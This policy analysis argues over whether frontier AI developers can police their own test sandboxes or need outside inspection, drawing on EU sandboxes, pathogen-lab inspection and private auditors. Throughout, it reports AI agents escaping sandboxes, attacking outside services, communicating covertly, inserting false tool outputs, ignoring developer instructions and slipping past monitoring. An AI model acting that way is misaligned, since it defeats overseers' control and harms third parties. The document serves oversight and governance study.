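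Much of what went wrong in 2026 came from mistakes that security engineers knew how to avoid long before frontier AI. Irregular left an internet connection open and nobody checked. OpenAI let thousands of agents share one package service, did not fix a publicly known weakness and did not monitor the tests live. The chief executive of Coder made this argument in TechRadar, in the article whose title calls the AI escape "a red herring". Coder sells software environments for developers and their agents, so it benefits if customers see containment as something they can buy.

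In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer argued more cautiously that sandboxing is harder than it sounds but tractable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. The engineer was responding to people who kept asking why the company could not simply disconnect its models or keep them in secure sandboxes. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that old principles, such as isolating systems and giving each program only the access it needs, matter as much as ever.

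The same report calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". The two statements are compatible. The faults are old, but agents search for them much faster and more thoroughly than people do, so a developer has to apply the known fixes everywhere and keep them in place. Suppose that containment depends on 200 settings, and that each has a 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is

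0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

Even a careful developer would have at least one wrong setting almost a fifth of the time, and a capable agent may well find it. OpenAI adds that gaps reappear through human error or several unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

Engineering mistakes also explain how the agents could get out, but not why they attacked. The AI publication Transformer called the July incident "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control", because the agents did something their developer did not want to reach the goal the developer had set. A developer could repair every fault in its sandbox and still have a model that attacks whatever it can reach. Defenders of sandboxing can fairly answer that sandboxes are meant to contain such models. But safety depends more on the sandbox when a model behaves worse, so there is more reason not to accept the developer's word that the sandbox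 works.

Some known fixes are also expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost. He may be right, but a developer that makes this judgement bears only part of the damage if it is wrong.

### Expertise and speed

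A stronger argument is that only developers can test a frontier sandbox properly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of the company's strongest models continuously attack its own research systems, trying to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. Usually only a model's developer can use it in such a test before its release.

These tests have found many weaknesses. After July, OpenAI cut many of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. Its testing agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents also broke out of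 the virtual machines meant to hold them and found a hidden way to communicate. OpenAI says it repaired the machines and added checks for agents that try to work together. An official working from a checklist would probably have found few of these problems. The results also show that the sandboxes were still weak after weeks of repairs.

A regulator would struggle to match the developers' resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so watching $50 million worth of model use costs roughly $10 million. METR and Redwood Research had about $400,000 worth of model use for their July investigation, which OpenAI provided for free. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to strengthen its security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. A public agency could hardly recruit that many in a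 year. Public bodies also make mistakes, as AISI did when it left internet access open in its own tests.

These are good reasons not to let a government agency design the sandboxes, but weaker reasons to leave developers unsupervised, because people without rare expertise could have questioned the summer's most damaging decisions. On June 27, an outsider with no frontier model could have asked why agents meant to work alone were exchanging messages and why the test was still running.

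Developers can also act faster than any agency. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the day it began searching its records. OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models across its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops the output if the system goes down.

The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene. A faster switch would have made no difference in June, because the staff on call decided not to intervene and the run continued for a week.

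### Rules that go out of date

OpenAI changed its standards repeatedly in the ten weeks after it discovered the July attack. In July it removed the package service that the agents had exploited. By August 18 it required monitoring for every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. From October 1 it trained its frontier models without any live internet access. If a regulator had turned OpenAI's June practice into law, the rule might have banned direct internet connections, which the sandbox that failed in July did not have. A rule based on the August practice might have approved connections that OpenAI's testing agents later broke through.

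OpenAI expects its methods to keep changing. On September 29 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. They recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to run, "an aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. If a law required such rigour now, nobody could yet comply.

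But a regulator can require a result and let the method change. OpenAI has already set itself one such rule, that it must always be able to keep a frontier model from getting onto the live internet without permission. That rule would not have gone out of date between June and October, although OpenAI's ways of meeting it did. Duties to keep records or report a failure also go out of date slowly. The harder problem is judging, before any model escapes, whether a developer has met a rule about results.

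Government approval before release, as with medicines, is a poorer fit. A drug has a fixed composition, so a trial gives evidence about the product patients will take. An AI model's behaviour depends heavily on the instructions, tools and safeguards around it. In OpenAI's experiments after July, for example, the ChatGPT software and instructions made attacks much rarer. An agency would have to decide which combinations it was approving, and whether to review them again each time the developer changed one.

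Dillingham pointed out that approval before release would also come after the dangerous tests. The objection therefore counts against requiring such approval, but it supports regulation in which an authority supervises the testing itself.

### Penalties and candour

If regulators fine developers for failures, developers may look for failures less thoroughly or keep quiet about them. Wei and Heim found this tension in several American industries. Anthropic described its July review as "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", meaning an inquiry that looks for causes rather than people to blame. Others might reasonably conclude that the law should avoid penalties, though Anthropic did not. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of failures that no frontier law clearly required them to report.

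The worry is real, but the size of the fine for a failure is only half the calculation. Suppose that disclosing a failure costs the company c in fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. If it hides the failure, there is a chance q that the truth comes out, and then it pays c plus an extra penalty s for hiding it. A company that cares only about money will disclose when c is less than q(c + s), which means

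s > c(1 − q) / q.

If disclosing a failure costs $10 million and hidden failures come out a quarter of the time, the extra penalty for concealment has to exceed $30 million. Lowering the fine for failures helps by reducing the cost of disclosure, but lawsuits and bad publicity remain, so even a lenient law needs a penalty for concealment.

The record before any such penalty existed was mixed. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a German wiki but did not disclose it. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). It acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after outsiders had reported it.

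In September, OpenAI announced a scheme for disclosing misbehaviour regularly and published six cases. In one, an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore its developer's instructions. Any employee can now flag a suspected case for review. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* reports a deadline of six business days for a case that is ready to publish and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. More complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties, so the incidents that hurt outsiders are the most likely to have no fixed deadline. A victim may need time to repair its systems, but this means the attack on Hugging Face would probably have had no fixed deadline either.

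### Models that anyone can download

A national regulator cannot supervise a test in another country, and it cannot recall an open model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, once people have downloaded it. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that developers can repair weaknesses in a model they keep on their own servers but have very little control over how people use an open one. Supporters of open models reply that defenders can use them too, and Hugging Face did use a downloaded model to investigate a break-in at the company. The Center thinks the balance generally favours attackers.

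Opponents of regulation conclude from this that strict domestic rules would slow responsible companies while others carry on. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have both argued for continued rapid development, The Standard reports. Both would lose from a slowdown, because Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on and Meta is trying to catch up with its rivals, but that does not make the argument wrong. OpenAI also expects hostile groups to start using AI agents for attacks soon, and a country whose companies stopped studying such attacks would be worse at defending itself.

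However, this argument doesn't favour sandboxes over regulators, because OpenAI's sandbox has no more effect on a model running on someone's computer abroad than an American law does. The worst known incident of 2026 also came mainly from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could download, and it ran on a company's own research systems, where a national authority could reach both the people and the machines. Foreign open models are a reason to cooperate internationally and strengthen defences, however a country supervises its own developers.

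### OpenAI's repairs and the September failure

Much of the case rests on the claim that developers find and fix their mistakes without being forced, which the events after July can test. OpenAI did make large changes. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post on August 18. Some other work remained paused until staff could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI says that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

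OpenAI's plan of action followed on August 26. Risky code now had to run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control. The company made monitoring compulsory for more of its training and testing, with the most serious alerts paging staff at any hour. It expected staff to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. It also promised a central response plan that would specify which teams must take part, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These measures closely address the failures of June and July, including the decision to let the June run continue.

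On September 20, 33 days after OpenAI had announced its new safeguards, another agent got out of its sandbox, this time during a training task rather than a hacking test. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to reach a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot 18 questions after establishing that the connection worked, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

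The questions seem to have harmed nobody, but several safeguards had failed. In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. An alert did reach a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, although OpenAI had allowed only 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm.

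OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised this behaviour. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. He also reports that the research company Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not answered his questions about this, so the September failure may have been larger than the company's account suggests.

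OpenAI still responded much better in September than in July. In July, agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alarm that led OpenAI to stop them. In September, monitoring caught the agent during its run, and the company published a technical report five days later. It restarted training on October 1 without live internet access, and later built its central stop system. The July repair had lasted less than two days and the August one about a month, which is progress, but both times OpenAI had restarted work behind a barrier it wrongly believed was sound.

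OpenAI's response to the September failure weakens the claim of self-correction. The company added blocking controls at two independent layers to close the gap, but its August plan had already described two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work. Either the training run did not count as high-risk, or the layers did not cover this route. An outsider comparing the plan with the actual systems might have noticed the difference before the failure.

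### Anthropic's halt and restart

Anthropic's record supports the developers' case in some ways. It halted its tests quickly, notified the affected organisations it could reach, and urged other companies to search their own records. It treated the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although an outside contractor had built the environments. On August 31 it announced that testing would resume, with tighter containment and monitoring, and new rules for outside testers.

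Anthropic was slower to discover that anything was wrong. In July, it contrasted its case with OpenAI's by saying it had found the incidents through its own proactive review. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, rejected this defence in a follow-up letter, noting that the earliest incident then under discussion had gone unnoticed for about three months and that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case that Anthropic found in August had gone unnoticed for even longer.

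Anthropic has also been frank about its tests, writing that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution. But it expects monitoring to become harder as models improve, and says finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

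Both companies were good at repairing faults once they knew about them. They were much worse at finding the faults of the spring and early summer, and outsiders or another company's disclosure prompted several of their admissions. The best counterexample is the September failure, which OpenAI detected and published itself. But senators and state attorneys general were by then demanding documents from the company, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act without that pressure.

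### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 people signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories write that AI could bring "a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed". They warn that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which would let AI systems speed up their own improvement.

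They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governmental tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools are meant for a slowdown if one ever becomes necessary. They are not asking for an immediate halt, and they do not mention inspecting sandboxes or fining companies. Their request still matters to the dispute about testing because more than a thousand people inside the companies were saying that their employers could not manage the pace of development alone.

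The critics objected quickly. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists complaints about naivety towards China and regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Others asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. This complaint is partly right, since OpenAI paused its training twice within three months. But the first pause lasted two weeks and the second ended 11 days after the incident that caused it, and a company can sustain a short pause much more easily than a long one while its rivals continue.

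Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the difficulty in its title. Suppose that two developers each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, gaining 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and end up with 2, although they could have had 3. A developer that spends a fifth more on monitoring faces a milder form of the same problem. A company that wants to be careful may gain from a rule that also binds its competitors, which helps explain why some developers have begun to ask for rules.

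Industry leaders disagree about whether to slow AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a three-step framework for slowing it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Huang and Zuckerberg disagreed, and Zuckerberg said that AI companies already have enough incentive to build safely. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 before it became law, but asked the state in August to strengthen it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.

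Some of the companies' critics also have doubts about regulation. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in protest, puts culture ahead of new laws, and thezvi, who endorsed the July letter, argues that no set of rules can withstand people determined to game them. Neither defends the present arrangement, but their views are a reason to doubt that a law would make a careless company careful.

By November, OpenAI had concluded that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone" for its most capable models, and it gave the July attack as the reason. It now combines sandboxes with monitoring, training in safer behaviour and safety reviews between stages of development. It says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when more time was needed to meet its standards. It names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewers of these decisions.

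## Can sandboxes be placed under outside supervision?

A government can put an outsider, rather than the developer, in charge of checking risky work while it is under way. In the EU's regulatory sandboxes, an authority agrees a test plan with the company beforehand. In the United States, federal inspectors visit laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Under a 2025 proposal, private bodies authorised by the government would certify AI developers. All three could in principle cover a hacking test at a frontier developer, but only the laboratory inspectors have containment as their main job.

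### The EU scheme from entry to exit

A company applies to a national authority to join an EU sandbox. The company must show that its AI system is not yet on the market or has changed substantially since it went on sale, according to a Greek news report, newmoney's *ΕΕ*. The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. Under the draft rules described in The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, the plan covers objectives, timelines, methods and safeguards.

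The authority advises and supervises the company during the test. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the company must reduce any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that appears. If no effective remedy exists, the authority can suspend the test temporarily or permanently and must tell the AI Office. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons.

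A regulatory sandbox does not necessarily involve a technical test. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) breaks the sandbox process into 29 activities and separates sandboxes that offer only legal guidance from those that add hands-on testing. A company can choose guidance alone, or bring test results that it produced itself.

The exit report also provides limited assurance. The recitals to the Commission's detailed rules, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), state that leaving a sandbox is not an approval and creates no presumption that the system complies with the AI Act. Authorities must take the report "positively into account" when they later assess the product. The public sees it only if both the company and the authority agree.

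The company remains liable for any damage its experiment does to third parties, but it is safe from administrative fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The same arrangement would be sensible for hacking tests. If OpenAI had agreed to a plan that required live monitoring, it would have lost its protection from fines by running the tests without that monitoring. Hugging Face could have sued whether or not OpenAI followed the plan.

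### Capacity, coordination and appeal

Each EU member state originally had until August 2, 2026 to have a sandbox running. The Regulatory Review reports that only one of the 27 had done so when EU negotiators agreed in May to extend the deadline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July, gives the rest until August 2, 2027.

In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) predicted that the Act's sandboxes would have trouble with capacity, coordination and attracting companies. On capacity, she notes that financial regulators' sandboxes take a lot of staff time and directly help only the few firms admitted. An AI authority has a harder job because the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in many sectors.

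The coordination problem arises because the work is left to national authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that some will have more resources than others, and that companies may deliberately choose the less strict ones. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage". The Commission's rules of November 10 set common selection criteria and templates, which partly answers the criticism but does not give small authorities more engineers. The rules also aim for mutual recognition of results, so a lax authority's exit report could carry weight in every member state.

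Participation in a sandbox is voluntary, and companies may not want to join. Ahern expects them to worry about confidentiality. A sandbox also cannot relax the Act's rules or give companies a presumption of compliance, which they can get by following recognised technical standards instead. Large developers with their own lawyers therefore have little reason to apply.

The best evidence for outside supervision comes from finance. Firms in the British financial sandbox raised significantly more capital after entry than comparable firms outside it, according to a study that The Regulatory Review cites. This shows that investors valued the regulator's attention, but it is weak evidence about whether customers were safer. Ahern finds little empirical research on whether regulatory sandboxes work.

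### The SANDBOX Act and frontier models

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal rule that hinders its AI product. The agency responsible for the rule would review the request, but the White House office could overrule a refusal. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. The company would have to explain the risks and how it would reduce them, and report certain harms within 72 hours.

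The EU scheme helps companies meet the rules, while the American bill would waive some of them. Regulatory sandboxes elsewhere in Europe can grant exemptions too. On December 4, EU governments agreed on general principles for sandboxes in any field, which allow temporary exemptions but call for procedures to end experiments that could cause harm, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*.

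The American bill would let companies seek waivers from federal rules, but almost none of those rules apply to frontier testing. No federal rule covers how a developer must contain a hacking test, so OpenAI would have had no such rule to seek a waiver from in July. The bill's reporting duty would bind only companies that had asked for a waiver.

The EU scheme is a poor fit for other reasons. It prepares products for sale, whereas OpenAI never meant to sell the research model behind most of the July attack. It gives small firms priority and free entry, and its obvious users are makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applicants. The part closest to frontier developers is an EU-level sandbox that the AI Office may set up for systems, such as ChatGPT, that are built on a company's own general-purpose model. Even there, small and medium-sized firms would have priority,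 and the authority would examine the finished product rather than earlier tests of the underlying model.

The Commission has dealt more directly with the largest developers. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### How inspectors supervise dangerous pathogens

High-containment laboratories have the same basic problem as frontier testers, because they must work with something dangerous in order to understand it. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health publish a manual that sorts laboratory work into four biosafety levels:

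- Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. An ordinary laboratory with a sink is enough.
- Level 2 is for moderate hazards. Staff restrict access and use safety cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets.
- Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The laboratory needs two sets of self-closing doors, and air must flow inwards.
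- Level 4 is for the most dangerous, such as Ebola virus. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into sealed cabinets, and they decontaminate everything that leaves.

The manual is only guidance. The binding rules come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture. It covers a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. A laboratory must register before it can hold any of them, and a registration lasts at most three years. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Inspectors can arrive without notice, and the programme can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration.

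A laboratory must notify the programme immediately if it discovers a theft, loss or release, and follow up in writing within seven days. A release includes an escape past the primary barrier, such as a sealed cabinet, and any exposure of a worker, even if nothing leaves the building. A similar rule for AI would have covered OpenAI's discovery on June 27 that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages.

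Releases happen regularly under this regime. Three CDC scientists, Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), counted the reports that the CDC received from 2004 to 2010 in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss, and Release Reports in the United States*. There were 727 reports, of which 639 concerned releases and 88 concerned losses. They included 11 infections of laboratory workers, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. About 10,000 people had approved access in an average year, which gives a yearly infection rate of

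11 / (7 × 10,000) ≈ 1 in 6,400 people with access.

Those figures are old and depend on laboratories reporting honestly, but nobody can calculate comparable figures for frontier AI. Anthropic and AISI both published how many runs they had reviewed and how many went wrong, but they did so voluntarily and counted different things. About 98% of the reported laboratory releases infected nobody, so a rule that applied only to injuries would have missed nearly all of them, as with the hospital incidents described earlier.

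### What inspection has caught and missed

Inspection can stop dangerous work before anyone is hurt. In July 2019, the CDC ordered the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to halt its work with listed pathogens. Inspectors had found several failures, including problems with the system that decontaminated waste water, but nobody was known to have fallen ill. The laboratory could resume only part of its work in November. By contrast, when OpenAI paused its hacking tests in July, it restarted them after two days without needing anyone's permission.

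Inspectors have also missed serious failures. In 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample from the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which was supposed to have killed it with radiation. As in the attack on Hugging Face, a recipient noticed the problem before the source did. Dugway had been sending out such samples for more than a decade, and they had reached nearly 200 laboratories. Its staff had tested too little of each batch to be confident that the anthrax was dead.

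A laboratory can also hide an accident. In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, and the university did not report it. A campaign group discovered the case the next year through public records requests. The CDC then suspended the university's work with listed pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty for failing to report the infection as well as for poor safety. The penalty was possible only because the law already required a report.

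Outside supervisors can have conflicts of interest too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) that the select agent programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversees, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run the programme, also run some of the laboratories. It also found that the programme had not formally assessed which activities posed the greatest risk, so its inspections might not target them. AISI would have the same conflict of interest if a government had it inspect developers' sandboxes, because AISI runs sandboxes too and has had a containment failure in one.

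### Where the comparison with laboratories fails

Scientists usually know how dangerous a pathogen is before they choose a biosafety level. AI developers often have to decide how to contain a test before they know how dangerous the new model is, because the test is how they find out. Laboratories face a similar problem with unidentified samples, and the cautious approach is to start at a higher level and relax the precautions once the results allow it. A developer could do the same by running a new model's first hacking tests with no outside connection and no shared services, though this would make the tests less realistic, as isolation usually does.

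The bigger difference is that a model may look for a way out, whereas a virus does not. An air filter that stopped a virus last year will stop the same virus this year if it is maintained, but a sandbox that contained one model may not contain a new one. Software also changes much faster than a building, so an inspector's findings may be out of date within days. The three-year registration that suits a laboratory would be far too long for a test environment.

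An AI inspector's job is in some ways easier than a laboratory inspector's. A sandbox can record every command and connection, and an inspector can read the records from another city. Investigators can also replay part of an incident many times with small changes, as Anthropic did with its own cases, whereas they can't rerun a laboratory accident this way.

The legal structure carries over best. An authority learns from registration where the dangerous work is, gets a count of failures from a broad duty to report, and can stop the work. Officials can do all this without knowing how to build a better sandbox. The biosafety levels carry over less well because they depend on a stable ranking of hazards and on barriers whose strength engineers understand. The sandbox strength scales described earlier rank types of mechanism, but nobody has shown what score a given model requires.

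### Private auditors with government authorisation

Developers can easily outbid a public inspectorate for the experts it needs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes leaving inspection to private bodies. A government would authorise and oversee several of them. Each could have its own technical standards and way of checking compliance, and would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused their models.

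Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which approach to governance works best, so he would let several compete. He also wants rules to apply to companies rather than to individual models. He writes that models change almost weekly, and that thresholds based on a model's properties missed an important new type, "reasoning" models, when they appeared. His proposal would cover a company's research practices and every model it develops, including those it uses only internally. On paper, this fits the July incident much better than most existing laws do, because it would have covered OpenAI's research model.

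The incentive fits less well. Ball's protection covers misuse by customers, and no customer was involved in the July test, so OpenAI would have remained liable to Hugging Face. That is good for victims, but it also means the reward for joining has little to do with how well a company contains its tests. A company that expects $50 million in lawsuits over misuse would pay $20 million for certification. A company that has no product yet and only tests models internally would gain nothing from certification, although its tests may be just as dangerous.

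Auditors could also compete by being lenient, much as Ahern fears arbitrage between national sandboxes. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. One possible safeguard would be to withdraw legal protection from every developer that a negligent auditor had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid auditors with a reputation for leniency, but they might also have a reason to help a failing auditor hide its mistakes.

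### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured how much it matters when auditors depend on the firms they audit. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund, and send other people to repeat some of the measurements.

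Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The factories then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The effect would probably run in the same direction for sandboxes, but its size may differ because measuring smoke is much simpler than judging a sandbox. Under the White House Accord, developers are choosing and hiring their own auditors ahead of a December 31 deadline, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

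Random assignment would be difficult for frontier AI because so few organisations can do the work. With four or five qualified assessors, a developer would soon be assigned the same one again. The other two reforms don't depend on having many assessors. Developers could pay into a common fund controlled by a public body, which could have a second team repeat a sample of the audits. AISI or CAISI might take on this role without becoming the main inspector.

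Outside evaluators can depend on a developer for access as well as money. METR and Redwood Research took no payment for their July investigation, but they relied on OpenAI to give them access, which an auditor with legal authority could demand.

### Evidence for certifying a test sandbox

An auditor asked to certify a test sandbox would need more than its design documents, because OpenAI had also tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July. The failures of 2026 suggest what else to ask for:

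- a map of everything the sandbox can reach, including services that several runs share and environments that contractors such as Irregular operate
- the actual settings of each run, recorded at the start and after every change
- permission to attack the sandbox with a model at least as capable as the one under test
- every alarm, with a record of who read it, what they decided and why
- a list of every running copy of the model, which the auditor can compare with the company's computing records.

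The auditor could also set off a false alarm without warning and see whether anyone stops the run. This would have been useful at OpenAI in the spring, when part of the weakness was how people responded.

These records can't be trusted if the company can secretly change them. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 requirements for the testing software in the EU's regulatory sandboxes, including controls on who can see what and a log that reveals tampering. In a simple log of this type, the software calculates a short fingerprint for each entry from the entry's content and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An auditor who holds a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change, but if only the company holds it, the company can rewrite the log and recalculate the fingerprints.

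Buscemi and colleagues' software has contributed to one official exit report, in a pilot that mainly tested how it combines and presents results. Its tamper-evident log so far works for two of the software's components. They acknowledge that the log's reliability also depends on accurate clocks and on who keeps the fingerprint. Even a perfect log would preserve any false tool output that an agent had inserted beforehand, as some agents did in July.

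The auditor would also have to come often enough. If a wrong setting lasts d days in a year and the auditor checks on m random days, the chance that at least one check falls while the setting is wrong is

1 − (1 − d/365)ᵐ.

An auditor who checks twice a year has about a 75% chance of checking during a fault that lasts six months, but only a 1% chance for one that lasts two days. Weekly checks would raise the chance for the two-day fault to about 25%. These are upper limits on the chance of detection, because the auditor may not recognise the fault. Occasional audits therefore suit long-lasting problems, such as a contractor's open internet connection. The auditor would need a continuous feed of the settings to catch brief ones.

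A certificate would have to name the model and the sandbox version, and lapse when either changed significantly. Under an opt-in scheme like Ball's, a developer that lost its certificate would also lose its legal protection, but this would not by itself stop the test. An auditor who found that agents had escaped onto the network would still need to call someone with the power to shut them down.
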